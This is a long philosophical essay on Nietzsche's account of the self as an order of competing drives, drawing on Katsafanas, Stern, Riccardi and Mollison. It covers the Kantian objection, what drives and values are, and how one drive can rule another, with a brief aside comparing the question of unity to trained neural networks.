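# Nietzsche's account of the self as an order of ruling and subordinate drives

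## Nietzsche's denial that the self is a given unity

Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900), a German philosopher who wrote mostly about morality, held that the self is a collection of competing drives. A drive is a lasting disposition toward a particular kind of activity, such as eating, fighting or finding things out. He thought most moral philosophy rests on the false assumption that each person is a single self or soul, which has desires, thinks them over and then decides. He also thought that a few people order their drives well enough to count as unified. His readers disagree about what that order is. Some think a ruling drive organizes the rest. Others think the order is agreement between what a person does and what she thinks of it on reflection. Both groups accept his claim that nobody is unified to begin with.

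### The indivisible soul and its replacement

Nietzsche's best-known denial that the self is a given unity is in section 12 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886). There he attacks "soul-atomism", the belief that the soul is indestructible, eternal and indivisible, which he blames Christianity for teaching. The name compares this belief to an older view in physics, that every force must belong to some particle of matter. According to Nietzsche, the eighteenth-century physicist Roger Boscovich taught people to do without the particle. Nietzsche wants psychologists to do likewise and accept that thinking goes on, since they need not assume an indivisible thing that does it.

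Nietzsche keeps the word "soul", though. He calls naturalists clumsy if they cannot touch the soul without losing it, and he offers other versions of the soul hypothesis: a mortal soul, a soul that is a multiplicity, and, in Helen Zimmern's old translation, the soul as a "social structure of the instincts and passions". Mollison (2023), in *Against Focusing on the Internal Conditions of Nietzschean Greatness*, quotes a newer translation, "a society constructed out of drives and affects", where an affect is roughly how it feels to be under a drive's influence.

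In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology*, an interview with Marshall, Mattia Riccardi, who has written a book on Nietzsche's psychology, says that one of the clumsy naturalists was probably Friedrich Albert Lange, who had called for a "psychology without the soul". Riccardi thinks their mistake was to lose sight of evaluation. People find things good or bad, and a psychologist who drops the soul may drop that too. Describing the soul as a society of drives keeps evaluation in view, since Nietzsche thinks drives make things look valuable. Riccardi also admits that Nietzsche never shows that the soul is such a society and only puts it forward as a hypothesis. Nietzsche's arguments are mostly against the single soul.

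Nietzsche wrote in numbered sections, and scholars cite him by section because the numbers are the same in every edition and translation. BGE 12 is the twelfth section of *Beyond Good and Evil*. *On the Genealogy of Morality* consists of three essays, so GM I:13 means the first essay, section 13. The numbering in *Twilight of the Idols* restarts with each chapter, so references to it also give the chapter's name.

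### Grammar, morality and the winning drive

Mollison finds three arguments against given unity in Nietzsche's books. The first concerns grammar. Descartes had taken "I think" to be beyond doubt. In *Beyond Good and Evil* 16, Nietzsche argues that it rests on several assumptions: that something does the thinking, that this something is a cause, that it is an "I", and that the speaker already knows what thinking is and how it differs from willing or feeling. In the next section he adds that replacing "I think" with "it thinks" does not help, because the "it" is already an interpretation. People reason that thinking is an activity, that every activity needs an agent, and that an agent must therefore exist, but they take the second premise from grammar. In GM I:13 Nietzsche compares this to the way we say that lightning flashes, as though the lightning were one thing and the flash something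 it did, when there is only the flash.

This argument is good but limited. It removes one reason for believing in a self behind the thinking, but a belief that people owe to their grammar may still be true. Getting rid of the doer also leaves open whether the doing is one or many, since a lightning flash with nothing behind it is still one flash.

Nietzsche also guesses in BGE 20 that philosophers who speak Ural-Altaic languages (a family to which nineteenth-century linguists assigned Finnish and Turkish) would see the world differently, because he believed that the concept of the subject was least developed in those languages. He gives no evidence for this. Mollison cites Buddhism, which treats the ego as a natural error, as a sign that people come to believe in the ego without either Indo-European grammar or Judeo-Christian morals. Buddhism is better evidence about the morals than about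 the grammar, because the early Buddhist texts are in Pali and related languages, which are Indo-European.

The second argument concerns who benefits from the belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Nietzsche* lists what morality assumes on his view: a single individual who is responsible for the action, a will that can choose among alternatives, and the freedom of that will from ordinary causes. The weak can use these assumptions to blame the strong. If strength is separate from its expression, the strong could have held back and are at fault for not doing so. Nietzsche says in GM I:13 that the "affects of revenge and hate" exploit the belief for this purpose. Belief in an undivided soul also lets people think of the soul as immortal, since something without parts cannot fall apart, and of all souls as equal, however much people differ.

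Again, this history explains why people hold a belief without proving it false, as Mollison concedes. It can lower our confidence in the belief by giving us some reason to think it would have spread whether or not it was true. But this works only if we have no independent reason for the belief and the history is roughly right, which is a lot to grant Nietzsche. In *Beyond Good and Evil* 21, he mocks free will as an attempt to pull oneself out of a swamp by the hair, but he also rejects "unfree will" and says that in real life there are only strong and weak wills. A reader can therefore give up the soul behind the deed and still talk about how much control a person has.

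The third argument concerns the drives themselves. In section 109 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche lists six ways of fighting a drive that torments us and says that when we fight it, our intellect is only the instrument of a rival drive. A man disgusted by his own temper would say that he himself disapproves of the anger. Nietzsche would say that another drive, perhaps a drive to be well thought of, is stronger for the moment, and that the man calls this drive "I". According to section 333 of *The Gay Science*, we are conscious only of the end of the struggle and mistake it for the whole.

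BGE 19 applies the same idea to willing. In one act of will, something commands and something obeys, and the word "I" covers both. The person then takes credit for carrying out the order as well as giving it, much as a governing class takes credit for the whole state's successes.

If Nietzsche is right here, a creature made of many drives would still feel like one thing, so feeling like one thing is not evidence of being one. But in this argument he assumes that the drives exist and does not show it. Someone who believes in a single soul with many desires can describe the angry man just as easily, as one person who has two desires and judges between them. Nietzsche needs the grammar argument to rule out that description, because it removes the separate owner of the desires.

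Nietzsche claims in *Daybreak* 119 that a person's picture of her own drives is hopelessly incomplete, and that she doesn't know their number or strength. This raises the question of how he can know so much about them. Stern (2015) emphasizes this problem in *Against Nietzsche's 'Theory' of the Drives*. He argues that Nietzsche gives incompatible answers about what a drive is, how much we can know about drives, and how conflicts between drives relate to conscious deliberation, so there is no coherent theory to reconstruct.

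Stern does allow that Nietzsche had a clear target, which Stern calls the "Socratic picture". In this picture, a person could have done otherwise, weighs his options correctly, acts on the result, knows afterwards why he acted, and is open to moral judgment for it. Stern also allows Nietzsche two coarse claims, that our drives compete to determine what we do and that conscious deliberation does not accurately reflect this competition. These claims are enough to deny that unity is given, but far from enough to explain what achieved unity would be, and on that question Stern's scepticism is a serious challenge.

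### The Kantian objection

A follower of Immanuel Kant would object that coherent experience needs one subject, whatever grammar and morals have added to that subject. To hear a tune, for example, somebody has to hear the last note as coming after the first. If one drive heard the first note and another heard the last, nobody would hear a tune.

Sahaj and Vandenabeele, in *Nietzsche and the Limitations of the Transcendental Reading*, set out Sebastian Gardner's practical version of this objection to Nietzsche. Nietzsche admires people who set their own values and keep their word. Such a person has to think "I will do this", and cannot replace that thought with the thought that a certain drive now dominates. Gardner accepts that drives may cause what she wants, but he claims that the "I" who wants it is presupposed and does not reduce to them. Sahaj and Vandenabeele give the example of John,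 who buys flowers and asks Julie on a date. An observer can explain this by John's drives, but from his own point of view John is aware that he, rather than a set of drives, asked her out.

Mollison builds a reply from section 354 of *The Gay Science*, headed *On 'the genius of the species'*. Nietzsche claims there that we could think, feel, will, remember and act without any of it entering consciousness, and that most of our life does go on that way. He conjectures, in what he admits may be an extravagant guess, that consciousness developed under the need to communicate. As the most endangered animal, humans needed help, so they had to make their distress understood, and to do that they first had to know what distressed them. A solitary predator would have needed none of this. Conscious thinking is the part of thinking that takes place in words, and words fit what people have in common,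 so a person who looks inward finds an averaged and simplified self. If this account is right, self-consciousness is a product of experience, so it can hardly be what makes experience possible.

The late origin of saying "I think" is a weaker objection to Kant than it looks. He held that experience needs a subject who could at any moment say "I think this", and this could be true however late people began to say it. Nietzsche does engage with Kant when he opens *On 'the genius of the species'* by claiming that we can think and remember without consciousness, but he supports the claim only with a brief appeal to physiology and natural history. Scholars also dispute whether the passage is about consciousness in general, as Paul Katsafanas argues, or only self-consciousness, as Riccardi does. On Riccardi's reading, people have conscious perceptions and feelings without words, and it still needs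 to be explained why that wordless experience is unified.

In *Beyond Good and Evil* 11, Nietzsche also proposes to stop asking how Kant's fundamental judgments are possible and to ask why we need to believe them. Creatures like us may be unable to live without a belief that is false. Sahaj and Vandenabeele quote a notebook entry in which Nietzsche makes the same point about the "I". Even if we cannot do without the "I", it does not follow that it exists. This does not show that the "I" is a fiction, but Sahaj and Vandenabeele think that Nietzsche does not need that claim. He attacks the idea that the "I" produces our actions, and one can give up that idea while keeping the first-person point of view. They point out that the word "I" applies equally to a person with a strong will and to one with a weak will, so its unity cannot be the kind of unity that distinguishes them.

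It seems best to grant the Kantian that experience has a single subject. This establishes unity of viewpoint, which Kant himself did not take as proof of a simple soul. Nietzsche cares whether a person's motives work together, and someone can have the unity of viewpoint needed to hear a tune from start to finish while wanting incompatible things.

### A description and an ideal

Nietzsche makes a descriptive claim that every human self is in fact many drives, and an evaluative claim that unity among those drives is a rare and valuable achievement. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they are consistent because many drives can be well ordered, even if they rarely are. He writes in BGE 212 that greatness means being "just as multiple as whole", and in *Twilight of the Idols* he praises the poet Goethe for having disciplined himself to wholeness. He speaks of corruption where anarchy threatens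 the instincts.

Nietzsche denies that the self is unified from the start, but he allows that some people can become whole, and he praises wholeness without bringing back the old idea of the soul. The denial and the praise need separate support, because one could agree that we are many and see nothing admirable in becoming one. Mollison points out one connection between them. If consciousness presents the self as unified by default, then a person's sense of being whole is poor evidence that she is. He concludes that we should look at what people do.

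### Published books and notebooks

Nietzsche stated the ideal most explicitly in a note of 1884 that he never published. The highest human being, he wrote, would have "the greatest multiplicity of drives", each as strong as a person can bear, and he also wrote of "one drive as master". He collapsed in Turin in January 1889 and did not recover. His sister Elisabeth took control of his papers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Nietzsche* recounts, and published a selection from the notebooks as *The Will to Power*. The editors chose and arranged its contents, though it looks like a book by Nietzsche. Scholars now mostly cite the notes from the German critical edition, the KSA, where the note of 1884 is KSA 11:27[59] (volume 11, notebook 27, note 59).

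Scholars disagree about how much weight such notes should carry. Martin Heidegger thought they were essential to understanding Nietzsche's philosophy. Riccardi disagrees and has a good example. Some interpreters, drawing heavily on the notebooks, say that Nietzsche's drives are tiny conscious agents inside us, which would make the theory close to absurd. Since Nietzsche never endorses this idea in his published works, Riccardi sees no reason to call it his considered view. A writer may well have rejected an idea that he tried out in his notes but left out of his books. Mollison quotes the 1884 note and then supports its central claims with published passages, which seems the right way to use such a note. This does not answer Stern's complaint, because the contradictions he finds are in the published books.

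### The same question about trained networks

The question of whether many tendencies add up to one agent now also arises for machines. A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its parameters, numbers that start out more or less random and can run to many billions. In training, a program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs fall short, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each parameter would reduce the shortfall, and adjusts them all accordingly. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, a very large number of times. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a score called reward rates the result, and training makes the kinds of action that scored well more likely. Nobody writes a goal into the network. Developers get a system that does well on what they measured, perhaps because it pursues a single goal,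 or perhaps because it has learned a great many heuristics, tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. Shard theory, a view of training that some AI safety researchers hold, starts from context-triggered influences of this second kind. It is an open question whether these influences stay separate or come to form one goal that governs behaviour across situations. Saying "the model wants to win" does not settle it, because grammar requires a subject in that sentence, just as it does in "I think".

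## What a drive is

Nietzsche calls a drive a *Trieb* or an *Instinkt*. He never defines either word, and he sometimes switches between them within a sentence, as in the first section of *The Gay Science*. Many of his examples are very different from hunger and thirst, the familiar examples of drives, which suggest a bodily need that grows until the person acts on it. Stern's collection of these examples includes drives to doubt, to analyse, to be benevolent, and to have "gentle sunlight and little talking".

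A drive persists after it is satisfied. A man with an aggressive drive may work it off in a game of basketball and want to fight again the next day. An urge, by contrast, pushes someone to do something now and may never come back. A desire usually has a particular goal and ends when the person reaches it, so someone with a headache stops wanting an aspirin after taking one. A habit can last as long as a drive, but it need not make anything look worth doing, as a drive does. For example, people who scratch their heads when they think don't look for occasions to scratch.

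In *Nietzsche's Philosophical Psychology* (a handbook chapter with the same title as Riccardi's interview), Katsafanas (2013) translates both *Trieb* and *Instinkt* as "drive", because the English word "instinct" suggests something inborn that we share with animals. He mentions Daniel Conway's view that from 1888 *Instinkt* means a *Trieb* that has been trained, but finds the evidence unpersuasive. Nietzsche uses his terms carelessly, so these distinctions are more Katsafanas's than his.

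### Knowing what one is doing but not what for

Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers used drives to explain clever behaviour in animals that could not have planned it. In a 1760 book, Hermann Samuel Reimarus gave the example of the caterpillar, which weaves an elaborate cocoon without ever having seen one. Nietzsche knew this tradition. He reviewed a book by the theologian David Strauss, and Stern notes that this book quotes Reimarus's definition. It says that drives let animals do, without practice or instruction, what perfect reason would have advised for their own good. Reimarus thought that God had supplied this reason, whereas Strauss, who had read Darwin, explained the behaviour by natural selection.

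These writers disagreed about how much the animal is aware of. Some followers of Descartes thought of animals as clockwork and compared the cries of a beaten animal to the noise of a spring. In their view, the caterpillar doesn't know that it is weaving. Others thought an animal may know what it is doing but not what for. G. H. Schneider, in an 1880 book that Nietzsche owned, gives the example of the cuckoo. The sight of a certain kind of nest with eggs excites her, and she lays her own egg there, but she can have no idea that another bird will sit on it.

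Katsafanas describes testing for this kind of ignorance by breaking the connection between the behaviour and its purpose. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gives up when the food stops coming, so it seems to know what the lever is for. A wasp that stores grubs for its young carries on even after its eggs have plainly been destroyed, so it seems not to know what the grubs are for.

Arthur Schopenhauer, the philosopher who influenced Nietzsche most, held that the sex drive aims at reproduction, although the lover may dread having a child. Since the prospect of a child would not move such a man, the drive motivates him by making one particular woman look like the source of boundless happiness. He notices her good features, overlooks the bad ones and finds the ordinary ones beautiful. He knows that he is planning to meet her, and may plan it with great care, but like the cuckoo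 he doesn't know what his behavior is ultimately for. The illusion ends once the drive is satisfied.

In *Value, Affect, Drive*, Katsafanas finds the same process in Proust. Swann at first thinks Odette's profile too sharp and her eyes too heavy. When he is in love, she looks to him like a woman in a Florentine painting. Years later he sees the tired eyes again and is amazed that he wasted so much of his life on someone who wasn't his type.

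However, Schopenhauer seems to be wrong about what the sex drive aims at. Katsafanas suspects him of confusing its aim with its function. Reproduction may explain why human beings have the drive, but the drive disposes them toward sexual activity. It is also hard to see why reproduction should be the lover's real aim while his love is an illusion. Nietzsche avoids the problem by saying that drives colour or gild the world. This implies only that Swann would see Odette differently without the drive, not that he would see her as she really is.

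The example of the lover also helps with a difficulty Stern raises. Reimarus's definition fits creatures that act as if they had a plan when they have none. But people who build houses do have plans, so it isn't clear what is left for a drive to explain. If Schopenhauer is right, the drive explains the content of a person's plans and why they look good to him.

### Drives as small agents

Nietzsche often writes about drives as if they were people. In *Beyond Good and Evil* 6, "every drive wants to be master" and tries to philosophize accordingly, and in a notebook entry each drive has its own perspective, which it would like to force on the others. Some scholars take this literally. Peter Poellner writes that Nietzsche ultimately treats drives "as agents themselves". Leslie Paul Thiele attributes to them agendas, worldviews and political relations with one another. Maudemarie Clark and David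 Dudrick call them "proto-persons" that command and obey.

The standard objection is that this commits the homuncular fallacy (from the Latin for "little man") of explaining a person's capacity by giving the same capacity to a part of the person. If we explain how a woman weighs reasons and reaches a decision by saying that her drives do so, we still have to explain how the drives do it. Katsafanas adds that Thiele's drives would each need to perceive, communicate and reason, which he finds scarcely conceivable. Poellner sees the difficulty himself. He finds no way for something unconscious to interpret or command, and concludes that Nietzsche's remarks about unconscious drives are indefensible.

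Clark and Dudrick have a better defence. Simpler abilities can explain a complicated one. A calculator, for example, can do long division although none of its parts can. Clark and Dudrick think commanding and obeying are simpler than valuing something or resisting temptation, so drives with these simpler abilities could explain the person's more complicated ones. Katsafanas doubts that they are simpler and points out that commanding and obeying require at least consciousness. He is right about commands in the ordinary sense, which somebody has to understand before obeying. Clark and Dudrick could reply that a drive "commands" another merely by regularly changing its effects, but such drives would no longer be agents in any interesting sense.

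Katsafanas also argues that reading drives literally as small agents makes Nietzsche less radical than he was. Nietzsche calls the ego a fable and wants to change our idea of a self. On the literal reading, he would only be saying that there are more selves than we thought.

Stern replies that Nietzsche sometimes does describe drives as small agents. One hypothesis in *Beyond Good and Evil* 12 is that the soul is a multiplicity of subjects. In section 333 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche writes that the fighting drives know very well how to make themselves felt and how to hurt each other. Since Nietzsche published both books, these passages also count against Riccardi's claim that conscious drives appear only in the notebooks. Stern adds that a crowd of small agents would still upset the Socratic picture, because no single mind would control what a person does. All this is good evidence that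 Nietzsche sometimes held the view, but it doesn't make the view a better explanation of agency.

### Drives as dispositions

At the opposite extreme, other scholars treat drives as dispositions, which avoids filling the mind with little people. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, as sugar tends to dissolve in water. Christopher Janaway describes a drive as "a relatively stable tendency to activate behavior of some kind", and Richard Schacht applies the word to any firmly established disposition that is reasonably specific.

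Accounts that treat drives as dispositions have trouble with Nietzsche's claim that drives evaluate and interpret. Katsafanas points out that on Schacht's account, a firm disposition to scratch one's head while thinking would be a drive, and so would a firm disposition to forget one's keys every morning. It makes no sense to ask what either disposition values or how it interprets the world. Anyone who defends an account this broad must either drop Nietzsche's claim or explain what separates these dispositions from the ones that do involve evaluation.

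John Richardson, whose two books give drives a central place in Nietzsche's philosophy, argues that a drive is a disposition that exists because selection favoured a certain result, as hunger exists because it got our ancestors to eat. The disposition is also "plastic", meaning that it produces different behaviour in different circumstances to reach the same result. For example, a hungry woman who finds the refrigerator empty walks to a restaurant. Nietzsche's own example is aggression, which turns inward as cruelty to oneself when a person cannot take it out on others. Richardson identifies a drive's values with its goals. His account gives drives a purpose without making them conscious, and it seems to exclude the head-scratching, which has no result that would explain why people do it.

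Katsafanas objects that a person can value something without having a disposition toward it, or the reverse. A typical ascetic has a strong disposition toward sex, produced by natural selection, but thinks that sex is bad and celibacy is good. On Richardson's account, he values the sex he condemns, and it is hard to see how he values the celibacy he admires. Katsafanas later adds an alcoholic who hates his addiction. His craving is plastic enough, since he will look for a party if he finds the bar closed, but he hardly seems to value alcohol. Richardson might reply that selection never favoured a disposition to drink whisky, but he can't say the same about the ascetic's disposition toward sex.

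Richardson anticipates the objection. He thinks that for Nietzsche the values built into our bodies ("body-values") matter most, and the ones we put into words ("agent-values") are secondary. On this view, the ascetic does value sex, whatever he tells himself. Katsafanas grants that one can read Nietzsche this way, but he thinks it is part of our idea of a value that it can conflict with what we feel moved to do. This doesn't seem decisive, because Nietzsche was willing to revise ordinary ideas, as he did with the soul. Katsafanas also has a more serious complaint. Nietzsche thinks that drives explain people's conscious values, such as the ascetic's praise of celibacy, and dividing values into two kinds doesn't show how.

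### Four features of a drive

Katsafanas takes his solution from an earlier book by Richardson, which suggests that value lies in how things matter to someone and so depends on feeling. He agrees that a drive is a disposition, but adds that it produces an affective orientation, a pattern of feeling and attention that makes some things look attractive or important and others not. For example, a hungry person notices the restaurants on a street, and someone who hates a colleague notices his flaws but not his virtues.

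The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch provides the most detailed example. A mother thinks her son has married a vulgar, juvenile girl. She is honest enough to suspect that she is jealous, and she makes herself look again. In time she finds her daughter-in-law spontaneous and delightfully youthful, though the girl's behaviour has not changed. On Katsafanas's reading, the mother saw the girl's gesture as juvenile from the start, rather than seeing a neutral gesture and then judging it. He also points out that Murdoch assumes the later view is more accurate. Nietzsche would not assume this, because the mother may have changed her mind to please her son.

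This gives Katsafanas a way to understand Nietzsche's talk of drives that interpret and evaluate. A drive can't do either by itself, but a person who has the drive sees the world in a selective and emotionally charged way, and this way of seeing is already an evaluation. Animals can evaluate in this way too, since it doesn't require reflecting on principles.

Katsafanas borrows Freud's distinction between a drive's aim, which is its characteristic activity, and its object, which is whatever the person directs that activity at on a given occasion. The aim of the aggressive drive is aggressive activity, and its object might be a rival, a punching bag or a driver who has just pulled in ahead. The aim identifies the drive and stays the same, even though the objects have little in common. Because the drive disposes a person to seek that activity, getting hold of a particular object never satisfies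 him for long.

If an aggressive man has no good object for his aggression, he will find a bad one. Suppose nobody at the supermarket has provoked him, but he takes the cashier's distraction for a snub and makes a rude remark. He believes the cashier deserved it, so he isn't simply giving in to a blind urge to be rude. A drive therefore affects what a person takes to be a reason for acting, which is how it can move someone who thinks about what he does.

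The last feature is constancy. A desire for ice cream may begin when someone passes an ice-cream shop and end when he has eaten some. A drive does not need such a prompt, and it keeps coming back throughout a person's life, as hunger does. Katsafanas goes further and says that drives can't be eliminated, only sated for a while. This is doubtful as a reading of Nietzsche, who describes drives in *Daybreak* 119 as starving and withering when a person's experiences give them no nourishment. It is safer to say that satisfying a drive does not get rid of it.

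All of this depends on what an affect is, as Fowles (2020) points out in *The Heart of Flesh*. Most commentators take Nietzsche's affects to be feelings of attraction or repulsion that are at least typically conscious. Fowles disagrees, citing a note of 1880 in which Nietzsche compares our idea of envy or hatred to that of a patient who mistakes the symptoms for the illness. People usually say that the sight of a bear frightens them and that the fear makes their heart race. On Fowles's reading, the sight of the bear makes the heart race, and sensing this bodily change then alters how the person thinks and attends. The affect is the whole process, and most affects never become conscious. If this is right, a drive could influence how someone sees the world without giving her any feeling that she would recognize as an emotion. Fowles relies a good deal on the notebooks, though the claim that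 most thinking never becomes conscious is also in *The Gay Science*.

### What it is to value something

The ascetic's sex drive makes sex look attractive to him, so we need to explain why he doesn't value it. Poellner, Clark and Dudrick think that to value something, a person must have a positive feeling toward it and also regard that feeling as justified.

Katsafanas finds this account both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because someone might feel drawn to skydiving once in her life, think the attraction reasonable because skydiving would be exhilarating, and never think of it again. She regards her feeling as justified, but it is too fleeting to be a value. The account is too strong because people can value things without regarding their attraction to them as justified. Nietzsche describes a Christian who is zealous about monogamy purely out of habit and has never asked whether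 his zeal is justified. He also thinks that scientists who pursue truth at any cost value asceticism without knowing it. These scientists can't regard an attraction as justified if they don't know they have it.

Katsafanas therefore holds that a person values something if and only if a drive gives her a positive affective orientation toward it and she does not disapprove of that orientation. The first condition excludes the passing fancy for skydiving, because a drive lasts. Under the second, the scientist counts as valuing asceticism, because he has no opinion about his attraction to it and so doesn't disapprove of it. The ascetic disapproves of his attraction to sex, so he does not value sex, however much it attracts him. By default we value whatever our drives aim at, and it takes some effort not to. A feeling of doubt or conflict is enough to count as disapproval, even without an explicit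 judgment.

This deals with the cases better than its rivals do, but it relies on a distinction that Nietzsche doesn't draw. He says in *Human, All Too Human* that no drive exists in man without some kind of evaluation. To reconcile this with the case of the ascetic, Katsafanas has to separate the favourable light in which the drive makes sex appear from the ascetic's valuing sex, which requires that he not disapprove of it. The disapproval also needs explaining. If *Daybreak* 109 is right that the intellect opposes one drive only as the instrument of another, then the ascetic's disapproval of sex comes from a second drive. What he values would then depend on how his drives relate to one another as well as on which drives he has.

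The definition also has to explain why people believe their values are justified. Katsafanas again uses Swann, who would mention Odette's beauty if someone asked why he loved her. Given what he sees, this is a good reason, but he sees her as beautiful because the drive is active. Nietzsche has the same thing in mind when he writes in the first section of *The Gay Science* that a drive surrounds itself with a "resplendent retinue of reasons".

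Sebastian Gardner objects that someone who believed she valued a thing only because of a drive could not go on thinking she was right to value it. Katsafanas answers that this depends on the value. A man may know that he likes wine only because he grew up among wine drinkers, and still value it with a clear conscience. A Christian who discovered that his faith was only the result of his upbringing would have more of a problem, because he expected his faith to rest on something better. Katsafanas also argues that things can go on looking the way a drive makes them look even after we learn the cause. A man can know that his love has no rational basis and still see the woman as a lover sees her. This seems true, but it shows only that the attraction would last, not that the man could still think it justified. The wine example is a better answer to Gardner because it addresses justification.

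### The dreams of *Daybreak* 119

Nietzsche's fullest account of how drives affect experience is in *Daybreak* 119. He asks why he has a tender dream one night and an adventurous one the next. A sleeper's body receives much the same stimulation every night, from the movement of the blood and bowels, the pressure of the bedclothes and the sound of church bells. He concludes that dreams are very free interpretations of these stimuli and that they vary because a different drive is active each night. Daily life feeds some drives and starves others by chance, and he guesses that dreams make up for some of what is missing. Dreamed food does not satisfy hunger, but most other drives can be satisfied in dreams.

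Nietzsche then claims that there is no essential difference between dreaming and waking. Suppose someone laughs at a man walking through the market. Depending on the kind of person he is and which drive is strongest at the time, the man may hardly notice, pick a quarrel, check his clothes, start to think about the nature of laughter, or be pleased to have cheered somebody up. In each case, Nietzsche says, a drive is satisfied. Katsafanas reads this as a comparison of kind, not of degree. Nietzsche admits that waking life is less free than dreaming, and the man really did hear a laugh, but what he experienced depended on his drives as well as on the laugh.

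The argument about dreams is weak. Nobody had checked that the stimuli stay the same from night to night, and a dream might vary with what the sleeper did that day. The argument is also circular if the only evidence for an active drive to tenderness is that the dream was tender. The market example is better because we can look at the rest of the man's behaviour. If he also quarrels with his brother and with waiters, we have some reason to say that he has a lasting disposition to quarrel and that it affected how he heard the laugh.

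Nietzsche returned to dreams in *Twilight of the Idols*. A distant cannon shot reaches a sleeper, who dreams a story that leads up to the shot and seems to explain it. He invents this cause after the sound but experiences it as coming first. Katsafanas calls the passage virtually identical to the one in *Daybreak*. Stern thinks it makes a stronger claim, because here the sound does not enter consciousness until it has an invented cause, and Nietzsche adds that we do the same when awake. Stern has a point, since the idea that drives colour what we perceive fits *Daybreak* well, but in *Twilight* something has already processed the sound before the sleeper is aware of it.

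### Stern's charge of incoherence

Stern thinks the two versions of the dream are typical. He denies that Nietzsche has any coherent account of drives, even of what they are. Nietzsche uses *Trieb* (drive), *Instinkt*, *Affekt* and *Hang* (a tendency or taste) in the same role. He calls revenge a drive in one place and an affect in another, and he does the same with fear. Anger is sometimes a drive, sometimes an affect, and sometimes a situation that a drive interprets. These uses don't fit a division in which drives and instincts are lasting and biological, a *Hang* is a lasting taste for something like luxury, and an affect is a brief storm of feeling, as it was for Kant. Hunger, the favourite example of Nietzsche's commentators, appears as a drive only once in the books he published, in the passage that treats it as an exception.

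Nietzsche is no more consistent about what drives do to conscious deliberation. Stern finds at least these positions in the published books:

- In *Daybreak* 129, deliberation is one powerful motive among several, and the others often defeat it without the person's noticing.
- In *Twilight of the Idols*, the will "no longer moves anything" and merely accompanies what happens.
- In *The Gay Science* 333, understanding is nothing over and above the way the drives behave toward one another.

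In *Daybreak* 560, Nietzsche says that we can tend our drives as a gardener tends his plants. Stern remarks that the gardener would himself "be made of carnations" if the other claims were also true.

Stern also directly attacks Katsafanas's definition, on which a drive makes certain things salient. A writer who italicizes a phrase also makes it salient, but he must have read it and have some idea of how readers will react. If drives do the same, they are small agents after all. If the claim is only that hungry people notice food, it is far from what Nietzsche wrote. The first half of this dilemma is not very troubling, because caffeine makes people jumpy without knowing anything about them, and a drive could change what people notice just as mindlessly. The second half is harder to answer, because Katsafanas wanted to make sense of Nietzsche's language, and the passage about drives that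 know how to hurt each other does not fit the weaker claim.

Katsafanas replies to Stern in *Recent Work on Nietzsche's Moral Psychology and Ethics*, though he is reviewing Stern's later book, *Nietzsche's Ethics* (2020), and not the article on drives. He argues that most of the confusion comes from Stern's uncharitable reading. For example, Stern sees a tension between Nietzsche's claims that Christianity prevents life from achieving its goals and that it promotes them. Katsafanas compares this to saying that heroin both promotes and prevents happiness. Both can be true, since the drug may give some pleasure now and ruin the chance of anything better. He also rejects the suggestion that Stern gives us Nietzsche's own words while others add to them, since every reading involves choices that the text does not force on us.

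His one remark about drives is that Nietzsche did not distinguish biology from psychology as we do, so it makes little sense to ask which of them drives belong to. This also counts somewhat against the article, which starts sorting out Nietzsche's terms by tying drives to biological needs. The looseness of the terms is probably not fatal to Nietzsche's account either. People use "love" for a feeling, a lasting attachment and a motive without necessarily being confused about love.

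In the heroin example, both claims can be partly true, but Nietzsche's claims about deliberation can't be reconciled this way. If deliberation is sometimes a powerful motive, it can't be even partly true that deliberation never moves anything. A charitable reading won't remove this conflict, so a reader has to decide which passages to give up. Katsafanas gives up the ones that deny conscious thought any effect, because Nietzsche also praises strong people for being able to suspend a decision and resist a stimulus. That choice is reasonable, but it means Katsafanas's account of drives leaves out something Nietzsche published. Stern doesn't object to a theory of drives inspired by Nietzsche, so long as its author admits where it contradicts Nietzsche.

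## How one drive rules another

Suppose a scholar has spent three weeks alone with a manuscript. On Tuesday evening she wants company so badly that she abandons her chapter and goes to a dinner. But she moved to this city because its archive holds the papers she studies, she met most of the other guests through her research, and she sits next to a man whose book she wants to ask about. Although her craving for company was stronger than her desire to work that evening, her work still determines where she lives and whom she meets.

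One drive rules another when it directs how the other finds expression. This differs from winning a contest, which happens when two drives favour incompatible actions and the person does what the winning drive favours. A ruling drive can lose several contests, so counting victories doesn't tell us which drive rules. A scholar's need for sleep beats her drive to work every night, but it doesn't decide what she does with her life. We learn more by asking what she would do if her circumstances changed. If her archive moved, and she followed it and made new friends there, her drive to work would rule her craving for company. The reverse would be true if her friends moved, and she followed them and studied whatever the nearest library had. Most people would do something in between, so ruling probably comes in degrees.

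In *Beyond Good and Evil* 6, Nietzsche calls every great philosophy an involuntary memoir of its author. He denies that a drive to knowledge produced it and says that some other drive used knowledge as a tool. Each of the basic drives, he writes, would gladly present itself as the purpose of existence and the rightful master of the rest. He makes an exception for scholars, who may have a real drive to knowledge. In a scholar this drive runs like a small clock that keeps going once wound, while his interests lie in his family, politics or making money. It hardly matters whether he becomes a philologist or an expert on fungi. A philosopher's morality, by contrast, shows who he is, by which Nietzsche means the order of rank among his innermost drives.

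If the man with the clockwork works ten hours a day, his drive to knowledge wins most of its contests, but it still doesn't rule anything. The woman at the dinner is closer to Nietzsche's philosopher than to his scholar, because her work rules even when it loses a contest. But the claim that every drive wants to be master doesn't explain what one drive does when it masters another.

### Six ways to fight a drive

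*Daybreak* 109 is more practical. Nietzsche lists six ways to fight a drive, and the scholar could try any of them on her craving for company:

- She could refuse invitations for longer and longer periods, until the craving withers.
- She could see friends only on Sundays, which would leave her in peace on the other days.
- She could go out every night until company disgusts her. Nietzsche warns that people who try this usually end like a rider who rides his horse to death and breaks his own neck.
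- She could connect every party with a painful thought, such as the contempt of a colleague she admires, until the idea of a party is itself unpleasant.
- She could take on some exhausting task or new pleasure that draws her energy elsewhere.
- She could weaken her whole body and mind, as ascetics do, and so weaken the craving along with everything else.

Not all of these would make her work rule her craving. The first and the last weaken the craving, and once it no longer moves her, there is nothing left to rule. The Sunday timetable comes closer, because she still wants company and her work determines when she gets it.

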